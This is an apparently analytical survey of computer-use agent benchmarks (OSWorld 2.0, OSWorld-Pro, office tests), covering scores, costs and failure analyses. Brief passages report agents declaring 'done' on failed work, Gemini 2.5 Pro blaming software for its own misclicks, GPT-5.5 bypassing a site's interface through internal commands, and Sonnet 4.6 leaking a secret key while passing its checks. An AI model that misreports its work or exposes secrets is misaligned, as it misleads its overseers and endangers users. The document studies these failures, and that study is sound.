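About 4 percent of these reports would be wrong for an agent that loses points on 5 percent of attempts, compared with 47 percent for an agent that loses points on half. (The value of $q$ pools all the models, and a particular model may report its failures more or less often.) A better agent's reports are therefore more trustworthy even if it is no better at noticing its own errors.

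*Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a study by Toloka, which sells training data, found a lower rate in business software. Models from developers other than OpenAI reported "done" on 28 to 45 percent of their failures. OpenAI's models did so less often, but only because they rarely wrote "done" after any run, successful or not. Rates like these partly measure how a model tends to end its runs, so they are hard to compare across tests.

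Artificial Analysis found that running a task again doesn't help much because the failures are fairly consistent. For Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Haiku and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, between 29 and 54 percent of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt, so choosing the best attempt could not recover them.

By the same figures, 46 to 71 percent of the losses were on items the model got right at least once. A perfect judge could recover all of those by picking the correct attempt at each item. The agent's own report is a poor basis for choosing, since the agent reports "done" in most cases anyway. Comparing two attempts and checking by hand wherever they differ would catch some of the errors, but not those the model repeats.

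### What the interface costs

Artificial Analysis ran the same tasks without the browser to see how much difficulty it adds. The models received the same briefs and files, with tools to run code, view an image and finish the task. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher than with the browser.

Opus already scored 100 percent on the other 50 tasks, so nearly all of its gain must have come from the two with a drawn line. This may be because an Office file can store a line as a shape with exact coordinates, which a script can read without tracing it. The gain from code therefore seems to come largely from avoiding visual errors, and is only weak evidence that the models have trouble clicking.

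The difference in cost is much larger. Terra cost $0.17 per attempt in the browser and $0.087 with code, and Opus cost $2.90 and $0.94. Astra and Sol also cost about half as much with code. On a separate set of longer banking tasks, code was about 80 percent cheaper for Terra and 90 percent cheaper for Luna. This is expected because an agent in the browser needs a new screenshot whenever it has to see the page, which adds to the cost, while a short script can change a thousand cells at once.

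The choice of model matters even more than the choice of method, since Opus cost 17 times as much as Terra in the browser for the same score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes Terra as a model for fast computer use and lists its price per token as a quarter of Opus's. If that ratio applies to these runs, Opus also used about four times as many tokens.

Earlier studies disagreed about which method gets more tasks right:

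- On 440 desktop tasks in *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), agents working through the screen did better at audio, presentation, communication and web tasks. Agents working through a command line did as well or better at documents, visual design, 3D modelling and video.
- *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the methods on 343 tasks that suit both. The screen agents passed more of them, with GPT-5.4 at 75.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 73.0 percent. But Sonnet took 622 seconds per task through the screen and 141 through the command line.
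- Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, found that the answer depended on the tasks. On OSWorld's short office tasks, Kimi K2.6 scored 68.9 using only the screen and 55.6 using only code. On office projects that take people 2.3 hours on average, it scored 0.8 with the screen and 14.4 with code.

The disagreement probably comes partly from the commands available and partly from the agent's reliability. In *GUI vs. CLI*, the command-line results depended heavily on whether the agent had reliable ready-made commands for each kind of work. Missing commands limit what an agent can do from the command line, while the screen gives it the same controls as a person. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse on long projects to small errors that build up over many clicks, and Kimi K2.6 is weaker than the models that scored 98 percent.

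The gap in accuracy seems to be closing for newer models. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash models the same operations either as buttons on a screen or as text commands. On four navigation and image-marking tasks, the scores were within four points of each other, and the models did better with the screen on two. If accuracy is about equal, the choice should usually depend on cost, and an agent with direct access to the files has little reason to click. Using the screen is worth the expense when the agent has no other way to operate a program.

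### How far "solved" goes

The ability is recent. *PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45 percent of 120 PowerPoint tasks, with an average partial score of 57 percent. Its tasks and grading rules differed from those behind the score of 98, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure progress, but few readers of that paper would have considered PowerPoint solved.

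Artificial Analysis has more support for the word than a high score. During development, it made tasks harder until a model failed, removed shortcuts, and added more of whatever had caused agents to fail. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. It also notes that leading models score close to the maximum on other public browser benchmarks.

A few months earlier, the startup Steelman Labs had argued the opposite in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026). It claimed that agents mostly avoid the interface, and that older benchmarks inflated their scores by using static pages and clean text versions of the screen. Neither objection applies to the office test, because its agents had no text version and could edit the files only through the interface. The startup also cited low scores on much longer tasks, and that objection still stands.

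The evidence supports the claim for short, clearly specified edits in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, but "browser-based office work" covers much more. These three programs are among the most heavily documented in the world, so a model has probably read about nearly every menu and shortcut it needs, while a company's own accounting system may have no public manual. Each task's instructions also have to be clear enough for a fixed script to grade the result, whereas a manager's request often leaves out which version of a file to use or what the finished table is for.

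Work that moves between applications may also be harder. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), agents did well within one application, but the best model completed only about 20 percent of professional tasks, many of which combined several applications. The study tested older models, and today's leading models would presumably do better.

The main office tasks and the company's own banking tasks differ most in length. The office tasks allow 108 to 170 turns, while the banking tasks allow 350 to 900 and come with a median of 10 source files.

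## Workflows that take people an hour or more

In June 2026, XLANG Lab released *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a successor to OSWorld. Its 108 workflows include filing an expense claim, completing a visa application and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for a task in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow, while agents needed about 30 steps for the older tasks.

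The human times are rough. Two people gave a range for each workflow, such as 10 to 30 minutes or 2 to 5 hours, and the researchers combined the midpoints.

### How the test works

Agents work on an Ubuntu desktop, as in the original, but the lab runs its own copies of 31 websites. MailHub stands in for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and VaultBank for an online bank. Every run therefore starts with the same inbox and bank statement, and the grading script can inspect both afterwards. Emails and chat messages can arrive while the agent is working. If information is missing or contradictory, the agent can ask a simulated user, a language model whose only information about the workflow comes from the designers.

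Each workflow has about 27 checks on average, and the script applies them to the final state of the computer and websites. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if workflow $i$ passes check $k$ and 0 if it fails, and let $w_{ik}$ be the check's weight, with the weights in each workflow adding up to 1. Over $N$ workflows, the two scores are

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k w_{ik}\,c_{ik}, \qquad \text{strict completion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_k c_{ik}.$$

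A single failed check makes the product 0. Most checks are ordinary code, and a language model grades the rest, such as whether an email suits its purpose. The checks graded by the language model make up 11.5 percent of the total score.

### An expense claim from start to finish

In one workflow, the user has attended the NeurIPS 2025 conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The supporting documents are in the inbox and on the desktop. One agent took 493 steps, which went roughly as follows:

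1. It read the employer's travel policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
2. It went through the inbox for receipts. An Airbnb receipt for four nights lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 for service and $247.38 in taxes before the total of $2,353.99, which is the figure the claim needs.
3. At step 139, it opened an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which weren't in the instruction or any email.
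4. At step 249, it filtered the bank statement for travel and compared two flight charges and two accommodation charges with the receipts.
5. It wrote a Python script that put screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents.
6. It filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the report at step 492.

The agent scored 0.76. It made mistakes with the location for the daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. Under strict completion this run is a failure, which seems fair, since an accounts department would probably send the claim back.

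The hard part is using the right details hundreds of steps after reading them. None of the steps requires an especially difficult click. The workflow also contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about, and it can change partway through when a new email arrives.

### The first results

The researchers gave each model up to 500 steps and its highest available reasoning setting, except for Qwen 3.7 Plus, which ran without extended reasoning. The first three models in this table could send several actions at once:

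| Model | Strict completion | Partial score | Cost per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 percent of the workflows, which contribute 20.6 points to its partial score of 54.8. The workflows it didn't complete must therefore have averaged about 43 percent, since $(54.8 - 20.6)/(100 - 20.6) \approx 0.43$. GPT-5.5 earned nearly as much partial credit as Opus 4.8 but finished far fewer workflows.

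Dividing cost by strict completion gives about $350 per finished workflow for Opus 4.8 and about $200 for GPT-5.5. Someone would also have to check the results to see which workflows were finished.

Allowing more steps helps some models up to a point. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, lists results for limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. Opus 4.7, sending one action at a time, completed 4.6 percent of the workflows with 150 steps, 13.0 percent with 300 and 13.9 percent with 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13 percent at every limit.

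Completion fell steeply on the longest workflows:

| Estimated human time | Workflows | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

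The last row covers only 17 workflows. A model that could finish 10 percent of such workflows would still fail all 17 about one time in six ($0.9^{17} \approx 0.17$). All four models failed all 17, which makes the result more convincing. It shows that success was rare at this length, but doesn't prove that it was impossible.

The same models also failed at least three quarters of the workflows that take people less than 45 minutes, so length isn't the only difficulty. Some jobs that are easy for people require things that agents do badly, such as closing a moving pop-up or watching an edited video to check it.

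### How small errors add up

Extending the earlier calculation for a 50-step task shows why long workflows are so much harder. With 98 percent reliability per step, independent errors and no repairs, an agent's chances of finishing 30 or 318 steps without an error are

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.98^{318} \approx 0.002.$$

If each step succeeds independently and any error fails the task, an agent with 98 percent reliability per step would finish 55 percent of 30-step tasks but only 0.2 percent of 318-step workflows. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9 percent of workflows in the setting that averaged 318 calls, which would require 99.4 percent reliability per step under the same assumptions.

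Neither assumption holds. Errors aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can spoil many later steps. An agent that misreads the travel policy may enter the wrong account code on every line of the claim, while one that reads it correctly may get every line right. Errors also cluster in workflows that don't suit the agent. If it is 99.9 percent reliable per step on half the workflows and 96.1 percent on the other half, it still averages 98 percent. But it would finish about 73 percent of the first half and almost none of the second, or 36 percent overall.

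Agents also correct some of their mistakes. If an agent errs on 2 percent of steps but notices and undoes four out of five errors, only 0.4 percent of steps leave an error uncorrected. Its chance of finishing is then $0.996^{318} \approx 0.28$, compared with 0.002 without corrections. Many steps can't do lasting damage, since 14 percent of the recorded actions were waits and others were only lookups. The formula therefore forecasts poorly, but it shows how much an agent can gain by checking its work.

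### Later scores, and which ones to compare

Newer models score much higher, but their developers haven't all used the same release of the test. Fixes to tasks or websites can change scores, so the designers number each release and advise comparing results only within one release. The first results come from the June release.

OpenAI reported partial scores of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the August release, using only the workflows that run without internet access. In simulations of response time, Astra took about 40 minutes per workflow and Sol about 75. OpenAI's announcement gives only partial scores for this test, so it doesn't show how many workflows Astra finished completely.

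Anthropic reported 41.7 percent strict completion and a 77.9 percent partial score for Claude Fable 5.1, averaged over five runs. It used the August release with later task fixes, and added fixes to the set-up and grading scripts that it had reported to the designers. Under the same conditions, Anthropic measured strict completion of 39.6 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 36.1 percent for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 is about two workflows out of 108. Fable 5.1 received zero on tasks where its safeguards intervened, which probably lowered its score.

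Fable 5.1's 77.9 percent and Astra's 72.6 percent are therefore not evidence that Fable 5.1 is better at this work. Opus 5 shows how much the conditions can matter, because several organisations have published scores for it:

| Published by | Version of the test | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August release with further fixes | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| OpenAI | August release, offline workflows, official settings | Not given | 70.2% |
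| Snorkel AI, higher entry | Release not stated | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Snorkel AI, lower entry | Release not stated | 31.4% | 68.3% |

Snorkel AI's two entries for Opus 5 both list maximum effort and several actions per call, but they differ by 13 points in strict completion, more than the gap between most neighbouring models on the leaderboard. OpenAI's table uses a score for Opus 5 that the benchmark's designers obtained themselves, and Astra leads that score by 2.4 points.

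Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 69.2 percent for Gemini 4 Argon on the offline workflows. That is the best of Google's three runs, whereas Anthropic averages five runs. Choosing the best run tends to raise a score even when the model is no more capable.

But these differences are too small to explain the improvement since June. Opus 5's lowest partial score in the table is 68.3 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Opus 4.8 in the first results. Even Fable 5.1, with the revised tasks and grading, failed at least one check in more than half the workflows.

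### What the agents missed

The researchers read recorded runs from the first models and concluded that the agents could usually click and write code but lost track of the work. They sometimes failed to follow plain requirements in the instruction, such as a file format or a naming rule. They also lost details they had found earlier. In a September talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), lead author Mengqi Yuan said that a model might read a number near the start and lose it by step 300.

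A purchase-order workflow tests whether agents notice new messages. The agent plays an accountant who must apply a manager's rules to several requests. While it works, the manager grants an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the chat only once will fill in the form using outdated rules. Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure but missed an approval that arrived late. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

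Agents also guessed or carried on when they should have asked the user. In a visa workflow, the programme costs $18,000 but the applicant's bank certificate shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the application without asking for better evidence. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for another certificate and checked it before submitting, but still lost credit because of a fault in the grader. Such faults are one reason to welcome later fixes, even though fixes make scores harder to compare.

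In 75 to 83 percent of each model's runs, the agent skipped the final check, meaning it stopped or declared the work finished while something important remained undone or unchecked. GPT-5.5 labeled the runs using reports on them, and people verified the labels. Each model ran each workflow only once, so the small differences between models don't mean much.

The agents spent less than 7 percent of their activity on recovery and repair combined. Opus 4.7 spent under 2 percent on recovery and roughly 3 percent on repair. The researchers see this as a promising place to improve, and the compounding calculation supports that view. But a low share alone doesn't prove that an agent neglects its mistakes, because a quick correction takes few steps and an agent that makes few mistakes has little to repair. The stronger evidence is that the agents spent so little effort on repair while so many of their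 results were unfinished or incorrect.

A run can also get a perfect score and still cause harm. In another workflow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every completion check while uploading a project to a code-sharing site, but the upload included a secret access key it had seen in one of the files. A separate safety check caught the leak but didn't affect the completion score.

OpenAI says Astra asks more focused questions and keeps track of earlier requirements when the user adds new ones. These changes address the right weaknesses. Astra's higher total score is consistent with OpenAI's description, but doesn't show which kinds of failure became less common.

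### Hidden state and moving buttons

The employee number in the expense claim is hidden state, information that the task depends on but the current screen doesn't show. The agent first has to infer that an old report might contain the number. It finds the number at step 139 and needs it again at step 290, when the old report is no longer on screen and the harness may have dropped the screenshot. Writing the number down would keep it available for step 290 but wouldn't help the agent work out where to find it.

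Agents have trouble with moving interfaces even when everything they need is visible. In a hotel-booking workflow, a promotional pop-up drifts around the screen and blocks the results. The agent sees the Close button in a screenshot, works out its position and clicks, but the button has already moved.

Suppose the button is $b$ pixels wide and moves sideways at $v$ pixels per second, and the click comes $\tau$ seconds after the screenshot. A click aimed at the button's old centre misses when

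$$v\tau > \frac{b}{2}.$$

Su and colleagues cite an average delay of 6.5 seconds for OSWorld. With that delay, a click aimed at the center of a 24-pixel button misses if the button moves faster than about two pixels per second.

The researchers describe some of these tasks as structurally impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots. This overstates the difficulty of the hotel booking, because by their own classification Opus 4.7 handled the pop-up and reached the checkout. Only six workflows involve this kind of movement, so they have little effect on the overall score, but one such pop-up on a real website can stop an agent completely.

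### Whether this still tests clicking

GPT-5.5 completed the hotel booking without using the room controls. At step 53, it began reading the website's code through the browser's address bar. By step 102, it had found internal commands for opening hotels, and at step 135 it sent one that opened the checkout for the right room. The grading script gave it full credit because the final state was correct.

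This wasn't an isolated case. The researchers judged that code, file edits or direct commands to a program were GPT-5.5's main method in 77 of the 108 workflows. These are the main methods of the two leading models in that analysis:

| Main method | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, files or direct commands | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| Visible interface | 4.6% | 26.9% |
| A mixture | 20.4% | 47.2% |
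| Mostly searching and retrying | 2.8% | 12.0% |

OSWorld 2.0 therefore tests whether models can get computer work done, and for some models it only partly tests clicking. Epoch AI found that scripts could also replace much of the clicking in the original OSWorld. The designers rejected some tutorial tasks that an agent could solve entirely with code, but agents can still take other shortcuts because the benchmark scores the final state.

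The heavy use of code also weakens the researchers' conclusion that basic control of the interface is no longer the problem. They found trouble with seeing or locating things on the screen in 20.4 percent of GPT-5.5's runs and 46.3 percent of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.5 may have had less trouble partly because it used the interface less. These figures don't disprove the conclusion, because the researchers recorded problems whether or not they caused the failure. But they show that such problems were still common in long workflows.

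In its July 2026 essay, the startup Steelman Labs argues that poor clicking is the underlying cause. It claims that agents mostly avoid the interface because they can't operate it as people do, and then waste effort on elaborate workarounds. It cites the hotel booking and a train-ticket task in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus sent purchases directly to the website's server. It also cites *WebGames*, a set of simple browser tasks that need quick reactions, on which people succeed more than 95 percent of the time and models do much worse. Steelman Labs has a stake in this argument because it is developing a separate, faster model to handle clicking.

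In the hotel booking task, a person would close the pop-up and choose the room with a few clicks, while GPT-5.5 spent more than 80 steps investigating the site's code. It would have had less reason to do so if it had been able to follow a moving button.

The argument is less convincing as a general explanation. The claim that agents bypassed the interface on most tasks fits GPT-5.5 but not Opus 4.7, which usually used it at least in part. Agents may also choose code because it is the better tool. In the Artificial Analysis office test, the best models handled the interface almost perfectly, but the same work cost about half as much or less with code. Steelman Labs also counts the large share of activity spent on perception as overhead from clicking, but much of that activity is reading receipts, policies and drawings, which an agent would have to do however well it clicked.

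An agent that avoids the mouse still needs to see accurately. In another workflow, an agent had to black out every spider in a video game recording. It wrote a script to draw the boxes, so it barely needed to click. But about eight and a half seconds into the video, it covered the right side of the picture while the spider was on the left.

### Open-ended work in the AI Village

In OSWorld 2.0, agents must produce a definite result, which is checked by a script. Agents in the AI Village, which AI Digest launched in April 2025, have much looser goals. Each agent has its own computer and talks with the others in a shared chat while the public watches. In the first project, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity over roughly a month, and viewers could send them advice. The agents could get something done over weeks of computer work, but it is unclear how much they would have achieved without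 human help and an interested audience.

Gemini 2.5 Pro later attributed its lack of progress to faulty software, when its own misclicks caused much of the trouble, and published an appeal for human help. This single episode with a 2025 model doesn't show how often current agents do the same. It does illustrate how an agent that mistakes a missed click for a broken program may spend hours reporting the fault without trying to click somewhere else, a risk that grows with the length of the job.

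## Studies of where recorded runs go wrong

A success rate doesn't show where a failed run went wrong, so researchers label individual steps or whole failures in recorded trajectories. Three studies from 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict, though much of the conflict arises because they counted different things. In one, more than nine in ten clicks by the best model moved the task forward. In another, planning mistakes and failures to check results far outnumbered bad clicks. In the third, an agent missed its intended target in 70 percent of the tasks on a website benchmark.

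### Which steps make progress

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, with later subgoals depending on earlier ones. To prepare a quarterly business review, for example, the agent has to create a spreadsheet of revenue and expenses, add totals and a chart, write a report with a table of contents, and put the chart into a presentation.

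For each step in a recorded run, annotators labelled which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step advanced it, and whether the step completed it. A reviewer labelled the same run independently, then compared labels with the annotator. The work took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels.

Labelling every new model's runs by hand would cost too much, so the researchers tested AI judges against the human labels and chose GPT-5.6 Sol to score 14 models. It agreed with the annotators on whether a subgoal ended up complete 94.1 percent of the time, almost as often as a second person did (95.6 percent). It was much less reliable on whether a single step had made progress, with a macro F1 of 0.75 against 0.94 for a second person. In this table, the share of tasks completed is therefore more dependable than the other columns, which give the share of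 steps of each kind that made progress:

| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keystrokes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 76.8% | 73.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 72.4% | 53.9% | 76.6% | 55.1% |
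| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 28.9% |

A click can hit its target and still make no progress. Under the labelling rules, an accurate click on the wrong menu counts as no progress, and so does checking something the agent has already confirmed. GPT-5.6 Sol's keystrokes made progress only 73.7 percent of the time, but this can hardly mean that it types badly, because it completed 93.1 percent of the possible subgoals and took 4.9 steps for each, the fewest of any model.

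Poor aim does seem to be a large part of MiniMax M3's problem. Wang and colleagues found that in its runs it often missed basic targets, such as the x that closes a window. They rarely saw this in Claude or GPT-5.6 models. Kimi K3's similar figure is harder to interpret because the model often packs several actions into one step, and each step gets only one label.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than its predecessor at drags and pointer moves, and the researchers suspect that Anthropic trained it specifically for this. But its task completion rate was only one percentage point higher, so skill at these actions probably determines success on few tasks in this test. The category is also a rough measure of dragging because it includes moving the pointer without pressing a button, which often changes nothing on the screen.

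Clicking well doesn't guarantee that a model will complete its tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B's clicks made progress about as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash's, but Qwen completed 32.1 percent of the tasks and Gemini completed 59.0 percent.

### Wasted steps and impossible subgoals

Even strong models sometimes spend a long time on actions unrelated to the task. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but got stuck several times, once for 59 steps of irrelevant actions. The run would get full marks if graded only on its final files, but the user would have paid for the wasted steps and waited through them.

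Some subgoals are impossible, for example because the task asks for a menu option that doesn't exist. The researchers kept these in the test to see what agents would do when they met one. The table gives the average number of steps that six models spent on each kind of subgoal:

| Model | Completed | Possible but not completed | Impossible | Possible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 93.1% |
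| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3 | 9.1 | 12.1 | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 32.2 | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 85.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 | 52.5% |

Wang and colleagues say Opus 5 recognises impossible subgoals quickly. It may simply give up early whether or not a subgoal is possible, because it also abandoned possible subgoals after about ten steps. It completed a smaller share of the possible subgoals than Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, which persisted much longer.

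An agent can't always know when to stop, because an option that seems to be missing may be in a submenu it hasn't opened. People agreed less about whether a subgoal was possible than about any other label, and the AI judge was much worse than people at judging this.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of tasks, but Opus 5 tended to leave more of the work undone when it failed. It missed 14.4 percent of the possible subgoals and failed 24.3 percent of the tasks. If failed tasks had about the usual number of subgoals, it missed an average of roughly $14.4/24.3 \approx 59$ percent of the subgoals in each one. The same estimate for Sol is about 27 percent. A person who had to finish the job would usually prefer Sol's failures, because most of the work tended to be done already.

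### Unfamiliar Linux desktops

OSWorld uses Ubuntu with its default desktop, GNOME. In OSWorld-Pro, 79 tasks use other versions of Linux, such as AlmaLinux, or other desktops, such as MATE. Open-weight models did worst on these tasks. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next completed 32.9 percent of them, compared with 66.7 percent of the tasks with rarely tested programs. MiniMax M3 completed 10.1 percent, compared with 40.2 percent.

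Wang and colleagues suggest that developers have little commercial reason to train on such systems, and that the models therefore learned mostly from Ubuntu and GNOME. This is plausible but untested. The two groups also have different tasks, so the drop could be partly due to harder ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unfamiliar desktops (78.5 against 76.1 percent), which suggests that the tasks weren't much harder in themselves. Its result doesn't show whether it had seen these desktops in training or could adapt to new ones.

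### When the verdict is wrong

Researchers need to confirm that a run failed before asking why. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 failure verdicts in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* and found that 23 were wrong. In 16 of those, the agent had done the task but the check rejected it, and in the other seven the task was broken. For five more runs, they couldn't tell from the recordings whether the verdict was right.

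| Benchmark | What it tests | Runs | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop tasks | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Imitation websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Web tasks that need images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
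| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one rejected run, an agent correctly listed the five posts that each recommended a single book. One AssistantBench agent got an error from its search engine and then encountered a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. The OSWorld runs used the version of the benchmark that XLANG had repaired, so those repairs didn't remove every fault.

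The samples are too small to rank the five benchmarks, and the 95 percent interval for the overall figure runs from 10.4 to 22.0 percent. The benchmarks' checks may also pass work they should reject, but the sample contains no runs marked as successes, so the study can't show whether the benchmarks' overall scores are too low.

A larger study suggests that rejecting correct work is a serious problem on web benchmarks. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' judgments of 1,302 runs with the results of the official checks. The checks passed only 55.9 percent of the runs that the experts judged successful. In one WebArena task, the agent must find the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The check requires the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it rejects the same answer in a full sentence.

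Errors in the official checks can reverse a ranking. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL beat GPT-4o by 29.5 to 25.6 percent under those checks, but GPT-4o led by 42.3 to 33.3 percent when experts judged the runs.

A simple formula connects the two studies. Let $c$ be the share of tasks an agent really completes and $r$ the chance that a check rejects correct work. Ignoring failures that a check wrongly passes, the share of failure verdicts that are wrong is

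$$\frac{rc}{(1-c) + rc}.$$

If an agent completes 30 percent of the tasks and $r = 0.441$, the value from Lù and colleagues, about 16 percent of the failure verdicts would be wrong. That is somewhat higher than the 10.7 percent of verdicts in which Dong and colleagues found a rejected success.

The same formula shows that the problem grows as agents improve. If a check rejects 5 percent of correct work, about 1 percent of recorded failures are actually successes for an agent that completes 20 percent of the tasks, compared with about 31 percent for an agent that completes 90 percent. Researchers who study a leading model's remaining failures without first checking the verdicts may mistake the benchmark's errors for the model's.

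### Why the genuine failures happened

After removing the wrong and unclear verdicts, Dong and colleagues had 122 genuine failures. Each received one diagnosis, the earliest failure that made the run unsuccessful:

| Stage | Diagnosis | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Going round in circles without finding another plan | 20 | 16.4% |
| Planning | Breaking a requirement of the task | 18 | 14.8% |
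| Planning | Relying on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Execution | Clicking the wrong place or control | 9 | 7.4% |
| Execution | Giving a tool invalid inputs, or needing an action it lacks | 6 | 4.9% |
| Execution | Losing earlier information | 2 | 1.6% |
| Checking | Feedback-blind repetition | 36 | 29.5% |
| Checking | Stopping too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Checking | Missing or mistaken check | 4 | 3.3% |
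| Unsorted | Ambiguous, or outside these stages | 14 | 11.5% |

Of the failures, 39.3 percent were in checking, 35.2 percent in planning and 13.9 percent in execution. By far the largest single cause was feedback-blind repetition, in which the agent repeats an action despite signs that it isn't working. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

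Repetition also appears in the planning group, and the two kinds can look identical in a recording. Dong and colleagues count repetition as a planning failure when the agent can't come up with anything else to try, and as a checking failure when it has a workable plan but doesn't detect that its action had no effect. A labeller has to infer the cause from the agent's written reasoning, which may not reveal it. Moving three runs from checking to planning would make planning the larger group. Together, the two kinds of repetition account for 56 of the 122 failures, however they are divided between the groups.

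Repetition is easy to look for because a script could scan a recording for the same action repeated on an unchanged screen, without using an AI model. The script would first need testing against human labels, because a slow page can also look unchanged for a while. A harness could run the same scan during a task and tell the agent that it is stuck.

These results come mostly from old agents. Lù and colleagues supplied 93 of the 150 runs, and their agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Llama 3.3 can't take images, so it must have worked from text descriptions of the pages. An agent that picks an element from a text list has fewer chances to misplace a click, which may help explain why grounding errors were so rare.

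### Hidden operations and other failure modes

Choi and colleagues sorted failures into four modes. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks and 50 tasks from WebForge, a website benchmark. They also tested it on AgentNetBench, where the model predicts single actions from saved screenshots. An AI judge labeled each failure with every mode that applied.

A cognitive failure is a wrong decision about the task, such as following the wrong plan or stopping too early. Visual state misunderstanding means misreading the screen, for example treating a closed menu as open. The other two are hidden operation blindness, which means failing to find an operation that isn't on the screen, and grounding errors, in which the action misses its target.

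One OSWorld task shows why hidden operations are difficult. The agent has to add the "dissolve" transition to the first slide of a presentation in LibreOffice Impress. The slide is already selected, but the transition settings are behind a small icon in the right sidebar. The agent understood the goal but guessed that the settings were in the Slide menu at the top, whereas someone who knows Impress would go straight to the sidebar. The agent could read everything on the screen correctly and still fail, because nothing visible showed where the settings were.

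Hidden operation blindness affected 67.1 percent of the OSWorld tasks but only 8.0 percent of the WebForge tasks. Websites usually put their controls directly on the page, while desktop programs keep many commands in menus, dialogs and keyboard shortcuts. Grounding errors were more common on WebForge, at 70.0 percent, than on OSWorld, at 27.5 percent. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to crowded web pages with many small targets.

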